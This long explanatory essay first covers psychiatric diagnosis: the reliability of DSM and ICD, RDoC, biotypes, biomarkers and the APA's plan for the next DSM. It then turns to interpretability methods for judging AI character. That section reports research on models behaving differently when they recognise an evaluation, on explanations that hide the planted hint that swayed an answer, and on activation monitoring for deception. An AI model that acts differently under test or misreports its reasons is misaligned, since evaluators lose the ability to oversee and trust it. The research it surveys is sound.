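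Psychiatric News (2012) reported that six diagnoses, including major depression and generalized anxiety disorder, had "questionable" but acceptable reliability. Kupfer, who chaired the task force, suggested that depression and anxiety fluctuate over several weeks, so a patient may really have changed between interviews. He also thought the trials' attention to new diagnoses that often accompany depression and anxiety had lowered the scores. Robert Spitzer, who led the work on DSM-III, had already objected to lowering the standard. In the letter *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (Spitzer, Williams and Endicott, 2012), he and two colleagues pointed out that researchers studying children's skin lesions had called kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor".

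The ICD-11 did much better in a study of 1,806 patients and 339 clinicians in 13 countries. In *The ICD-11 developmental field study of reliability*, Reed, Sharan and colleagues (2018) found kappas from 0.45 for dysthymic disorder, a long-lasting low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. But both clinicians attended the same interview, which makes agreement easier, as it does for raters who score the same EASE recording. Reed and colleagues warn that a reliability figure depends on the method as well as the classification. A smaller study with paired psychiatrists, *ICD-11 Guidelines for Mental and Behavioral Disorders of Children and Adolescents*, found kappas of only 0.46 to 0.53 for mood disorders, anxiety disorders and ADHD in 52 young patients. The DSM-5 design is closer to what happens when a patient changes doctors, so its low figure for depression is more worrying.

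Brain scans do not easily solve this problem. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, pooled studies that had scanned the same people twice during tasks and found an average reliability of about 0.4, where 1 is perfect. That statistic differs from the kappas above, but a measure that changes so much between scans is a poor basis for decisions about individual patients.

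### The distance between RDoC and the clinic

For *Psychiatry and the Sociology of Novelty*, Pickersgill (2019) interviewed 16 influential figures in American and British mental health research, eleven of them psychiatrists. Several liked RDoC as a stimulus for research, and a former NIMH leader said that it freed investigators from the "cognitive tyranny" of the DSM. But most interviewees expected it to do little for patients soon. Psychiatrists ask about mood and sleep, and one prominent researcher said that no ordinary psychiatrist would wonder, "does this patient have a problem with positive valence systems?"

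A senior member of the American Psychiatric Association raised a more specific difficulty with "frustrative nonreward", RDoC's construct for reactions to being denied a reward after repeated effort. He said nobody knew how much of it was pathological, so nobody could say when to begin treatment. He also found it hard to imagine the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, giving up approval by diagnosis. But the FDA has done something similar in cancer. In 2017 it approved pembrolizumab for tumours with a certain genetic defect, wherever in the body they had started, after trials showed that the defect predicted a response to the drug. Psychiatry's main obstacle is therefore the lack of such a predictor.

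Sixteen hand-picked leaders cannot represent the profession. Many of them also resented Insel's control over research money, and Pickersgill concludes that the way Insel introduced RDoC provoked stronger feelings than its content did. The problem of when to treat still exists, regardless of what anyone thinks of Insel.

American researchers and clinicians had used the same categories for 35 years, so a doctor who read about a new treatment could tell whether the participants resembled her own patients. First worried that she could not easily do this if researchers recruited people by the strength of their reward response, so he wanted every RDoC project to report its participants' DSM or ICD diagnoses as well. In the same 2012 discussion as Frances, Aaron Mishara and Michael Schwartz recalled a more radical idea from the nineteenth-century neurologist John Hughlings Jackson, who wanted one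 classification for science and another for practice. First's proposal would offer much of the benefit of having two classifications, because researchers could group people however they liked and clinicians could still interpret the results.

Insel told Wired magazine in 2017 that he thought his 13 years of promoting neuroscience and genetics as NIMH's director had helped to get many "cool papers" published, at a cost of perhaps $20 billion. But he added, "I don't think we moved the needle in reducing suicide", and said the same of hospital admissions and recovery, as quoted in Good Science Project's *Mental Health at NIH*. In a later book, he wrote that while researchers studied risk factors for suicide, the death rate rose by 33%, and that people with schizophrenia were still dying 20 years early.

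This is a remarkable admission from the person who had promised that better classification would lead to better treatment. It is weaker evidence about RDoC, which began halfway through his time in office and accounted for only part of the spending. Suicide rates also depend on many things a research institute does not control. The sharper criticism is that other studies went without money. The psychologist Kristina Olson recalled that she and her colleagues, desperate for funding, had considered flying participants to Seattle for brain scans because she thought the scans would make their study easier to fund. The study did not need them, and they would have added about a million dollars to its cost.

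### The case against the categories

Symptom categories are not necessarily well founded just because clinicians rely on them. The five-symptom threshold for depression, for example, is arbitrary. But health services need a cut-off to decide whom to treat, as they do for blood pressure, and a circuit score would need one too. A fairer criticism is that nobody chose the DSM's cut-offs by showing that people above them benefit more from treatment.

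Overlap between disorders is a more serious problem for symptom categories. Good Science Project cites a study of nearly 6 million Danish medical records in which every mental disorder raised the risk of every other, however different their symptoms. We would not expect this if the disorders were separate diseases. Many patients also fit no category well. In the 2018 survey by First and colleagues, about 12% of ICD-10 users and 19% of DSM users often or routinely used "other" or "unspecified" diagnoses.

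Prescribing suggests that clinicians consider symptoms as well as diagnoses. Waszczuk, Zimmerman and colleagues (2017), in *What do clinicians treat: Diagnoses or symptoms?*, found that outpatients' symptoms helped predict which drugs they received, even after controlling for diagnosis. For example, a psychiatrist may choose a sedating drug because a patient cannot sleep, whatever the diagnosis.

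These are good reasons to describe patients in more detail, but not to favour circuits over symptoms. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, which Rief and colleagues compare with RDoC, uses statistics to group symptoms that tend to occur together and arranges the groups under broader dimensions. It needs no brain measures. The ICD-11 has also moved in this direction by letting clinicians who diagnose a psychotic disorder add a profile of the patient's positive, negative, depressive, manic, psychomotor and cognitive symptoms. Positive symptoms are additions to normal experience, such as hallucinations, and negative symptoms are losses, such as withdrawal.

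### Can brain measures guide treatment yet?

Researchers have tried to improve on symptom categories by sorting patients into biotypes, groups defined by biological measures instead of by diagnosis. In *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 801 people with depression or anxiety, nearly all of them unmedicated. They scanned each person's brain at rest and during emotional and cognitive tasks, then scored how far its circuits departed from those of healthy people. A computer used these scores to sort the patients into six biotypes.

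About 250 of the participants had been randomly assigned to one of three antidepressants or to a behavioural therapy. Those with overactive cognitive regions responded better to the antidepressant venlafaxine than other participants did, and those with a different biotype responded better to the therapy. Results like these could change what a clinician prescribes, but six biotypes and four treatments make 24 combinations, with an average of about ten people in each. Differences between such small groups can easily arise by chance.

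The evidence for the "cognitive biotype" comes from a larger sample. In *A Cognitive Biotype of Depression* (2023), Hack, Tozzi and colleagues reanalysed a trial in which 1,008 unmedicated adults with major depressive disorder received one of three antidepressants. About 27% performed poorly on tests of cognitive control, such as holding back a response. Among the patients who had scans, those who performed poorly also showed less activity in the prefrontal regions that support such control. About 39% of all the poor performers recovered on the drugs, compared with 48% of the other patients. A psychiatrist could use this result to warn a patient that the usual drugs may not be enough, but not to choose an alternative. She could also identify the group with computerized tests, without a scanner.

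An earlier set of depression biotypes shows why replication matters. In 2017 Drysdale and colleagues reported four biotypes based on resting brain scans. When Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) applied the same method to 187 other patients, they found no convincing evidence that the groups existed.

The psychosis biotypes have a better record. Clementz, Sweeney and colleagues (2016) tested the cognition and eye movements of 711 patients with schizophrenia, schizoaffective disorder or psychotic bipolar disorder, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The patients fell into three groups that cut across the diagnoses. One group had poor cognition and weak brain responses, another had poor cognition and overactive brain responses, and the third was close to normal. In 2022 the same consortium found almost identical groups in 717 new patients. As Hakak-Zargar and colleagues point out,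 symptoms overlapped considerably between the groups, so a clinician could not have found the groups by interview.

The 2022 result is strong evidence that the groups are repeatable, though it would be stronger from an independent team. It does not show that patients in different groups need different treatment. Researchers could test that by randomly assigning patients within each biotype to one of the same two drugs and checking whether the better drug differs between biotypes. Drug developers are still working out how to run such studies. *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development* (Magaraggia, Di Cesare and colleagues, 2026) covers the use of RDoC in early trials of treatments that cross diagnoses.

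### How accurate would a test have to be?

A biotype can be real and still be useless for choosing a drug if the test for it is too inaccurate. In an invented example, 250 of 1,000 people with depression belong to a biotype. Drug A helps 30% of people in the biotype and 50% of everyone else. Drug B helps 50% of people in the biotype and 40% of everyone else. Without a test, a psychiatrist should give everyone drug A, because it would help 450 people and drug B would help 425.

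With a test, the clinician can switch patients who test positive to drug B. Each correct switch raises a patient's chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, and each mistaken switch lowers it by 10. The result depends on the test's sensitivity (the share of people in the biotype it detects) and its specificity (the share of everyone else it correctly rules out).

| Sensitivity and specificity | Correct switches | Mistaken switches | Extra recoveries per 1,000 patients |
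|---|---|---|---|
| 60% each | 150 | 300 | 0 |
| 70% each | 175 | 225 | 12.5 |
| 80% each | 200 | 150 | 25 |
| 90% each | 225 | 75 | 37.5 |

A test that is right 60% of the time would produce no extra recoveries, even though it is more accurate than a coin toss. At 80%, the psychiatrist would have to test 40 people for each extra recovery. The base rate matters as much as the accuracy. If only 100 of the 1,000 people belonged to the biotype, the same 80% test would lead to 80 correct switches and 180 mistaken ones. Two fewer people would recover than without the test.

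The general rule is that switching helps only if

sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) > (people outside the biotype ÷ people in it) × (harm of a mistaken switch ÷ benefit of a correct one)

In the first case, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which the 60% test exactly matches. In the second, it is 9 × 0.5 = 4.5, but the 80% test reaches only 4.

A test is less valuable in practice than it appears from the table, because if drug A has not helped after several weeks, the psychiatrist can try drug B without a test. The test mainly saves those weeks, which matter a great deal to someone who is suicidal and less to someone with milder symptoms. Its benefit must also justify its price. If a short computerized task identified the biotype as well as a scan did, clinics could offer it to far more people.

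## What does the plan for the next diagnostic manual take from each side?

The American Psychiatric Association, which publishes the DSM, now has to decide how much room to give biological measures that look promising but cannot yet guide treatment. In January 2026, *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announced five papers by a committee that had been working since May 2024 under the psychiatrist Maria Oquendo. The papers are a practical test of whether psychiatry is moving away from symptom categories. The committee knew RDoC, the main alternative, well because Bruce Cuthbert, who used to lead RDoC, co-led the subcommittee on biomarkers.

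The committee chose to keep the categories and add to them. It accepted much of the criticism, including the complaint that DSM disorders are not "natural kinds", groups that exist whether or not anyone classifies them. It also accepted that only a minority of patients have the classic form of a single disorder. Awais Aftab, who reviewed the papers in Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026), quotes its reason for keeping categories anyway: "Clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options." For example, a psychiatrist has to decide whether or not to prescribe lithium.

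That reason does not fully support the committee's position. Finite options require a cut-off somewhere, as with blood pressure, but the cut-off need not be a count of symptoms. *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (Oquendo, Abi-Dargham and colleagues, 2026) makes the better argument that clinicians must treat people now and nobody has a replacement ready.

### Four domains

The new structure comes from Öngür, Abi-Dargham and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of DSM*. A clinician would describe each patient under four headings:

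- **Context:** income, culture, surroundings, development, other medical conditions, daily functioning and quality of life.
- **Biology:** any measure of the brain or body, from genes and scans to cognitive tests and data from wearable devices.
- **Diagnoses:** the familiar categories with ratings of severity. A clinician who knows too little to be specific could stop at a broad category such as psychosis.
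- **Features shared across diagnoses:** problems such as anxiety or poor concentration that may not deserve a diagnosis of their own.

The first domain reflects several demands made by critics of circuit research. In particular, including quality of life gives weight to the patient's own judgement, because two people with the same impairment may rate their lives very differently. But the committee would measure it by questionnaire rather than by interview.

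Psychiatric Times' *Is a New DSM Necessary, and How Should It Look?* compares the plan to the "axes" of the DSM's fourth edition, on which clinicians recorded medical conditions, social stresses and overall functioning alongside the diagnosis. The fifth edition dropped the axes. It included scales for symptoms that occur across diagnoses, but put them in a back section that many readers took to be optional. The committee now wants functioning and quality of life to be essential elements of the manual, though it concedes that even questionnaires of 12 and 16 items may be too much for many clinics.

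### The example patient

Öngür and colleagues illustrate the model with a patient who has three diagnoses. The middle column of the table gives their entries, as Aftab reports them. The last column gives examples of what a clinician might do with each entry.

| Domain | Entry | What it might change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Low income, threat of job loss, physical abuse in childhood, irritable bowel syndrome | Appointments outside working hours; help with the employer; questions about the abuse; a drug that is easier on the bowel |
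| Biology | Amygdala hyperreactivity on a brain scan | Nothing yet |
| Diagnoses | Prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder with dissociative symptoms, alcohol use disorder, each with a severity rating | Which therapies to offer and in what order; whether the patient can safely stop drinking at home; insurance codes |
| Shared features | Anxiety | A symptom to track; a check on whether it comes from the trauma or from alcohol withdrawal |

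The diagnoses still matter most, since the evidence on treatment and the insurance codes both depend on them. The context entries matter too, since this patient could lose the job by attending a weekly appointment at eleven in the morning.

The scan adds the least. The amygdala helps to detect threats, so a psychiatrist who has diagnosed post-traumatic stress would not be surprised to find it overactive, and deleting the entry would not change the treatment plan. Aftab argues that the manual must explain what each part of the description implies for treatment, and this entry shows why. The example includes the scan to leave room for future findings.

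None of the entries records who died or what the patient believes about the death. A patient who thinks "I should have made him see a doctor" and one who cannot picture a life alone could have the same four-part description, yet they may need different conversations. A good clinician would ask, but the form would not prompt them to.

Aftab makes a related criticism, calling the lack of a domain for psychological factors an "inexcusable oversight". He is referring to lasting characteristics that clinicians can measure, such as personality traits, attachment patterns, recurring distortions in thinking and the ability to reflect on one's own mind. Therapists use these to choose between teaching skills and exploring the past, and to anticipate trouble in their relationship with the patient. If the example patient expects to be abandoned, one cancelled session might end the therapy. Aftab proposes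 a fifth domain with short, validated tests. This would help therapists, but the phenomenologists' objection would remain because traits are not experiences.

He also wants the manual to explain its thresholds. The example patient cannot be diagnosed with prolonged grief until 12 months after the death. According to Aftab, the manual's developers reportedly set a more cautious limit than the research supported because they feared a public backlash. Spitzer, who led DSM-III, said that depression required five symptoms because four had seemed too few and six too many.

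### What the biomarker subcommittee considers ready

The subcommittee considers no biomarker accurate enough for routine psychiatric diagnosis, apart from tests for Alzheimer's disease. In *The Future of DSM*, Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues (2026) single out four candidates: the psychosis biotypes, the cognitive biotype of depression, an inflammatory marker and genetic risk scores. They add that patients with psychosis who have low "intrinsic" electrical activity in the brain may respond better to the antipsychotic clozapine, if further studies confirm it.

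The inflammatory marker is C-reactive protein (CRP), which the liver makes in response to injury and infection. Any clinic can order a blood test for it. The subcommittee reports that about 27% of depressed patients have raised CRP, and that these patients respond better to certain other antidepressants than to selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most common type.

A specialist told HMP Global Learning Network, a publisher for clinicians, that in several studies patients with inflammation responded less well to SSRIs, although this finding still needs confirmation. The evidence that these patients do better on drugs that act on dopamine or noradrenaline, such as bupropion, is preliminary. A high CRP therefore gives a psychiatrist some reason to doubt that an SSRI will work, but less reason to expect one of these other drugs to work better.

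A high reading can also have several causes. KFF Health News' *Psychiatrists’ Use of Biomarkers Could Open a New Window Into Mental Health* describes Amanda Miller, a neuroscientist who became depressed during pregnancy and took four antidepressants and two antipsychotics over two years without benefit. Her family doctor then noticed a raised autoimmune marker, a specialist diagnosed lupus, and her depression lifted soon after she started a steroid. The case is a good argument for blood tests but weaker support for an inflammatory subtype of depression, because the test led doctors to a different disease that they already knew how to treat.

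Andrew Miller, who studies inflammation and depression at Emory, wants the next DSM to include an inflammation "specifier", a note that a clinician adds to an existing diagnosis (Emory University, 2025). *From case-control averages to validated subgroups*, a review of such markers, recommends a more limited use, in which researchers would measure CRP to choose participants for trials of drugs that act on the immune system but would not treat it as a stand-alone test for depression. Under either proposal, patients would still be diagnosed with depression, and the blood test would only subdivide the category.

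Genetic risk scores are further from clinical use. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. People in the top 10% for schizophrenia have 2.3 times the odds of the diagnosis, but the disorder is so rare that most of them will never develop it. Suppose that 1% of people outside the top tenth develop schizophrenia. Then about 23 of every 1,000 people inside it would too. In a population of 10,000, the top tenth would include only 23 of about 113 cases, so a doctor who screened by score alone would miss about four out of five. The subcommittee itself warns that the scores may be biased towards some populations and may add little to what a doctor learns by asking about family history.

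The subcommittee's next task is to write criteria for listing candidate biomarkers. Proving that any biomarker works will take large, coordinated studies, and funding for these is uncertain. According to a count cited by KFF Health News, the US government cancelled at least 128 NIMH grants, worth almost $173 million, in 2025. It later restored some of them.

### If the biology succeeds

The committee's long-term aims go beyond adding notes to categories. The American Psychiatric Association says the process for adding biological findings should ultimately provide "biologically grounded diagnostic categories". A scientist who served on the biomarker subcommittee until August 2026 wrote in Nautilus' *I'm Part of the Team Writing the Next Bible of Psychiatry* (2026) that serious mental illnesses are "at their core, brain disorders", though the article also gives upbringing, trauma and other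 social influences a large role. RDoC's leaders had dropped that phrase by 2022. The plan for the next manual thus follows the modest version of circuit-based classification, while the strong version remains a hope for later editions.

Oquendo and colleagues describe how finding a disorder's biological cause can reduce patients' access to care. Earlier editions of the DSM listed Rett syndrome, a severe developmental condition, with autism. After geneticists found its cause, the developers of the fifth edition removed it, and some American insurers stopped paying to treat its psychiatric symptoms, although the symptoms had not changed. The committee fears that the same could happen with Alzheimer's disease, and that psychiatry could lose each disorder it manages to explain. It therefore wants conditions to stay in the manual after their biology is known. This sensible policy concedes something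 to the critics of reduction, since a person with Rett syndrome still needs psychiatric care after the gene is identified.

### Validity and the five blind spots

Some critics think the committee has avoided the main scientific problem. A July article in Psychiatric Times (2026) argues that the question of whether the diagnoses are valid should come before any debate about biomarkers or social context. Oquendo and colleagues call the concern valid and humbling. They reply that researchers may not yet have found the true boundaries between disorders, and that they need provisional categories to look for them. Insel, however, had argued that provisional categories keep researchers from finding anything better. The new biology domain could ease his worry a little, because clinicians would record measures that cut across diagnoses, even when those measures don't predict any particular diagnosis.

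An editorial on the roadmap goes further and lists five blind spots. The first is public health. DSM-based systems class roughly a quarter of people in rich countries as mentally disordered each year, and the editorial complains that the committee never asks whether this reflects worsening social conditions or overdiagnosis. Second, it argues that we can infer little about any one person from differences between groups. Third, according to the editorial, the roadmap has no plan for including how people experience illness. Fourth, people who have been patients advise on the manual but do not design it. The fifth is the purpose of diagnosis, since current diagnoses are a poor guide to the help a person needs but can change how that person sees himself.

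In *Do we understand the real-world consequences of a future DSM?*, Lars Veldmeijer and Jim van Os (2026) call this last effect an "identity intervention". Veldmeijer writes as someone who has received psychiatric care and van Os as a psychiatrist.

The committee has partial answers to two of these points. It promises to include "people with lived experience as experts", but hasn't yet explained how much power they will have. It also recognizes that patients and doctors come to treat diagnoses as fixed things, and hopes that education and the domain of shared features will discourage this. The argument about groups is too broad, because it would also count against drug trials, which all report averages but still help doctors prescribe better. The argument is convincing for weak predictors such as the polygenic score, which would be wrong about nearly everyone it singled out.

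The editorial proposes keeping broad categories for insurance and planning, dropping most of the finer ones, and leaving the rest to a conversation between clinician and patient. As Jaspers wanted, the conversation would both explain what caused the condition and seek to understand what it means in the person's life. It would also cover delusions that Jaspers thought nobody could understand. The example patient would probably keep the diagnosis of post-traumatic stress but lose the note about dissociative symptoms. Losing the note matters only if patients with dissociation need different treatment, which trials can test. The editorial acknowledges that such conversations vary from one clinician to the next, which is the problem symptom counts were meant to solve.

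The plan is not final. In June, Jonathan Alpert, a vice chair of the committee, told Psychiatric Times (2026) that even the chapter headings might change. The association has given no release date. The committee wants an online manual with updates about once a year, so it could add a psychological domain or a biomarker without waiting for a new edition.

The committee has yet to decide how context should affect a diagnosis. *What Makes Us Human?* (Lavretsky, Jeste and Eyre, 2026) describes two people who meet the criteria for major depression. One is grieving the end of a marriage of several decades, while the other has a deep melancholia that has little to do with circumstances. The context domain would at least record the difference, but the committee's proposals for using social information mostly concern how much care to give. Under one proposal, a patient who meets the criteria and also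 faces several hardships would qualify for more intensive help. In Wakefield's account of disorder, a painful loss may instead be a reason to doubt that the person is ill at all. A clinician could accept both points and offer the divorced patient more support without a diagnosis, but an American insurer would normally want a diagnostic code before paying for it.

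## How is AI character judged from internal mechanisms, and where do the labels come from?

The American Psychiatric Association's biomarker subcommittee must decide when a brain measure adds anything to what clinicians already learn from patients. AI developers face a similar decision about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but they can examine a model's internals far more closely. A brain scan averages over many thousands of cells, whereas a researcher with a copy of a language model can read every number in its computation, change any of them and run the same conversation again. She may hope to learn about the model's character, meaning its stable dispositions to act across situations, such as honesty or flattery.

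### What researchers can observe

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple linked calculations, trained to predict the next piece of text. For each piece of text, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises them layer by layer. Many concepts correspond roughly to an activation direction, a pattern in which certain numbers rise and others fall as the concept becomes more prominent. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model writes and check whether the text changes. Probes and steering are tools of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its behaviour.

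*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), uses a test from child psychology to compare behavioural tests, probes and steering. Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. A model passes if it answers that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, but the puzzle may have been in its training data. A probe could check whether the activations encode where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, separately from where it really is. Steering could then change the encoded belief to "green". If the model now answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, it probably uses the encoded belief to answer. Van Duijn and colleagues consider evidence from steering the strongest of the three kinds, but also the scarcest.

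### The case for looking inside

A reductionist about AI character would say that only evidence about internal mechanisms can justify a claim about a model's dispositions. The best argument for this view is that a model can produce the same output for different reasons. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives an example. Suppose a network can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to give the same denial either by imitating a version of Alice who lies or by switching to Bob, who really does not know, whenever the Olympics come up.

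A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of label in computer code, only when someone is evaluating it. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated. If a model were honest only when it recognized an evaluation, the evaluator would not see its dishonesty. A team at Anthropic monitors the activations of the company's models for signs of deception and of awareness of being evaluated, according to MATS's *Jack Lindsey*, a profile of the team's leader.

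Asking a model for its reasons does not solve the problem, because its explanation can leave out what influenced its answer. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong answer was correct. This increased how often three models chose that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. When explaining their choices, three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

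These are good reasons to distrust a handful of test answers or a model's account of itself, but they are not enough to support the reductionist's claim. Further questions might distinguish Alice from Bob. If the network has switched to Bob, it may also seem ignorant of a famous 2023 film in the same reply, whereas a lying Alice would have no reason to hide that she knew of it. A model that recognises tests is harder to deal with, because it may take the follow-up questions for a test too. Even then, researchers need behaviour to interpret what they find inside the model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that interpretability researchers often work out what a component does by altering it and observing what the model then writes.

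### Persona vectors, step by step

In 2025 Anthropic published a method for finding persona vectors, the directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) applied the method to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model.

Sun and Zhang first described altruistic responses in plain English as ones that emphasize helping other people, often to the speaker's disadvantage, without expecting anything in return. A second AI model wrote 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as giving to charity and helping colleagues. Qwen answered each dilemma under five instructions that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it. A third model rated every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang kept the pairs in which the answer meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and the other scored less.

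They then averaged Qwen's activations over each answer and subtracted:

v = (1/n) × Σ (Pᵢ − Nᵢ)

Here Pᵢ is the average activation for the altruistic answer in pair i, Nᵢ is the average for the other answer, and n is the number of pairs. The result, v, is the persona vector. Each layer has its own vector, and Sun and Zhang mostly used the one from layer 20 of 28.

This example uses two numbers per answer, though real activations contain thousands. If altruistic answers average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 2), the difference v is (2, −1). To score a new answer, researchers multiply its activations by the matching numbers in v and add the results. An answer with activations (2, 0) scores 2×2 + 0×(−1) = 4, and one with (1, 3) scores 1×2 + 3×(−1) = −1. To steer the model, they add a multiple of v to its activations while it writes. Adding v once to (1, 3) gives (3, 2), which raises the score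 from −1 to 4.

Sun and Zhang tested the vector in economic games. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to someone who has no say. Qwen gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when they added three times the vector. Its reasons changed too. The word "utility" appeared 1.5 times per response when they subtracted three times the vector and 0.02 times when they added it.

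Subtracting the vector worked less well. Mild subtraction made the model slightly more selfish, but stronger subtraction raised its offers again in two of the games. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of a single dimension inside the model. Large changes in either direction also damaged the text, which sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

### Fifty-three traits in two models

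In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two open models. They called a trait "natural" if the model's score for it was at least 70 out of 100 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. A trait was "steerable" if its score started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. It was "intractable" if its score started low and barely moved, or if the method failed to produce a usable direction.

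| Kind of trait | Traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a therapy patient | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and personality | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Carrying out tasks | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

There are 18 general traits for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples of "evil" answers that the standard procedure needs. The method can reveal a trait only after someone has gotten a model to display it.

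A psychologist who did not know the results marked seven of the 17 therapy traits as desirable and ten as undesirable. Six of the seven desirable traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, were natural in both models, and none of the undesirable traits was natural. The psychologist's labels therefore matched the results on 16 of 17 traits, but they are one expert's opinion. The match also mainly reflects how the models behave by default, which Zeng and colleagues measured before they added any vector.

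Zeng and colleagues reproduced most of the table from unsteered behaviour. Using only the judge's scores for ordinary answers and whether the model refused to produce examples, they gave 92.5% of traits in Qwen3-8B and 88.5% in gpt-oss-20b the same label as the full procedure. The vectors also showed how far each trait would move, which ordinary answers could not. The largest movements were in traits such as exaggeration, flattery and making things up.

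### Where the word "altruism" comes from

Nothing in the list of numbers identifies it as altruism. The trait's meaning comes from the ordinary-language description that researchers use to extract it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents needing only this description as an advantage of the method. The judge applies the same ordinary concept when it selects the examples and again when it rates the results. Borsboom and colleagues similarly argued that a neuroscientist would have to learn what a patient believes before finding the brain state that encodes it.

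The problem matters in practice when an everyday concept has several parts. Sun and Zhang also made a vector for forgiveness. Adding it raised the judge's ratings in every game, but in some games the model's choices became less forgiving. In the Trust Game, where the other player had already betrayed it, the steered model wrote at length about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious $30 or so. Without steering, the model more often sympathized with the other player and pointed to what both could gain.

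The description asked for responses that "emphasize" second chances, so Sun and Zhang arguably requested a direction for talking about forgiveness. They noticed that the words and the money didn't match only because they compared the two. Whether the vector represents forgiveness depends on whether people mean mainly words or deeds by the term, and a closer study of the activations could not have settled that.

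Using more judges would not remove the difficulty. In *PERSONA* (2026), three judge models from different organizations gave similar scores to the same steered answers, so the scores are less likely to reflect one judge's quirks. In psychiatric diagnosis, this would be called evidence of reliability. But three judges that had all learned from similar text what forgiveness sounds like could give matching scores that all fail to account for the $30. Sun and Zhang acknowledge that using one model both to judge the games and to rate the traits risks circularity, and they call for human ratings. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b graded its own answers.

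### What a direction can add to its label

A defender of the method can accept all this and reply that a label's origin does not limit how researchers can use the direction. Doctors first identified diabetes from thirst and sugary urine, but a blood test can now find it in people who have no symptoms. Sun and Zhang built their altruism vector from dilemmas about everyday life, and it changed how much money the model gave away in games they had not used to build it. Developers could similarly use a direction as a warning of behaviour that nobody had thought to test.

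Studying a direction can also lead researchers to revise its label. According to Marks and colleagues, the 2025 work on persona vectors found that "evil" breaks down into components for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Two models with the same "evil" score might therefore need different corrections. Sun and Zhang found that a vector built from a model's own altruism was less effective than a purpose-built vector at changing how generous the model expected other players to be. The model represents its own altruism and the altruism it expects from others partly separately, although the same English word covers both.

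Researchers sometimes label a mechanism only after finding it. In a study that Marks and colleagues also describe, Wang and colleagues examined versions of GPT-4o that had become harmful in many ways after narrow training on bad examples. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many components without starting from a list of traits. One component controlled the harmful behaviour more strongly than the others. It was also active when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. They had to read those quotations to choose the name, but they didn't have to guess the trait in advance.

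Holtzman and Tan (2025) argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* that interpretability has so far mostly confirmed hypotheses researchers already had, while discoveries came from trying new inputs and observing the answers. The toxic persona is a partial answer to this argument because it was new, although researchers looked for it because they had already seen the models misbehave.

The finer components are no more final than the labels they replace. Williams and colleagues note that the number of components a sparse autoencoder yields depends on the experimenter's settings, and researchers have no principled basis for choosing among the results. They doubt that a network has one true set of parts, and they think researchers should choose the division that best helps them predict or change what they care about. A developer who wants to stop insults may need the finer components, while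 one who wants a general alarm may do better with the broader label "evil".

### What would count as evidence?

Researchers often claim more about a direction than their experiments support. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about directions by the kind of evidence they require, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as the example.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
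|---|---|---|
| Certain activations predict refusal | Researchers can read refusal off this layer | Whether the model uses these activations to refuse |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect on the prompts tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works against new tricks |
| For one harmful answer, a particular change would have produced a refusal | A claim about that one answer | Whether the same change would work on other prompts |

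By this standard, the altruism vector has passed the middle test in a set of games. This does not show that the vector is the mechanism of altruism, because other changes to the activations might have had the same effect.

Eftekharizadeh shows that a successful intervention can be misleading. He looked for a direction that encoded which wrong answer the expert had favoured. In one model, he found a direction that predicted this almost perfectly. Intervening on it had a clear effect, larger than that of intervening on a random direction of similar shape. He then repeated the procedure with scrambled labels, so that the new direction could not encode the expert's choice. Intervening on this new direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the apparent influence of the expert's opinion was therefore a general result of disturbing the model in that place.

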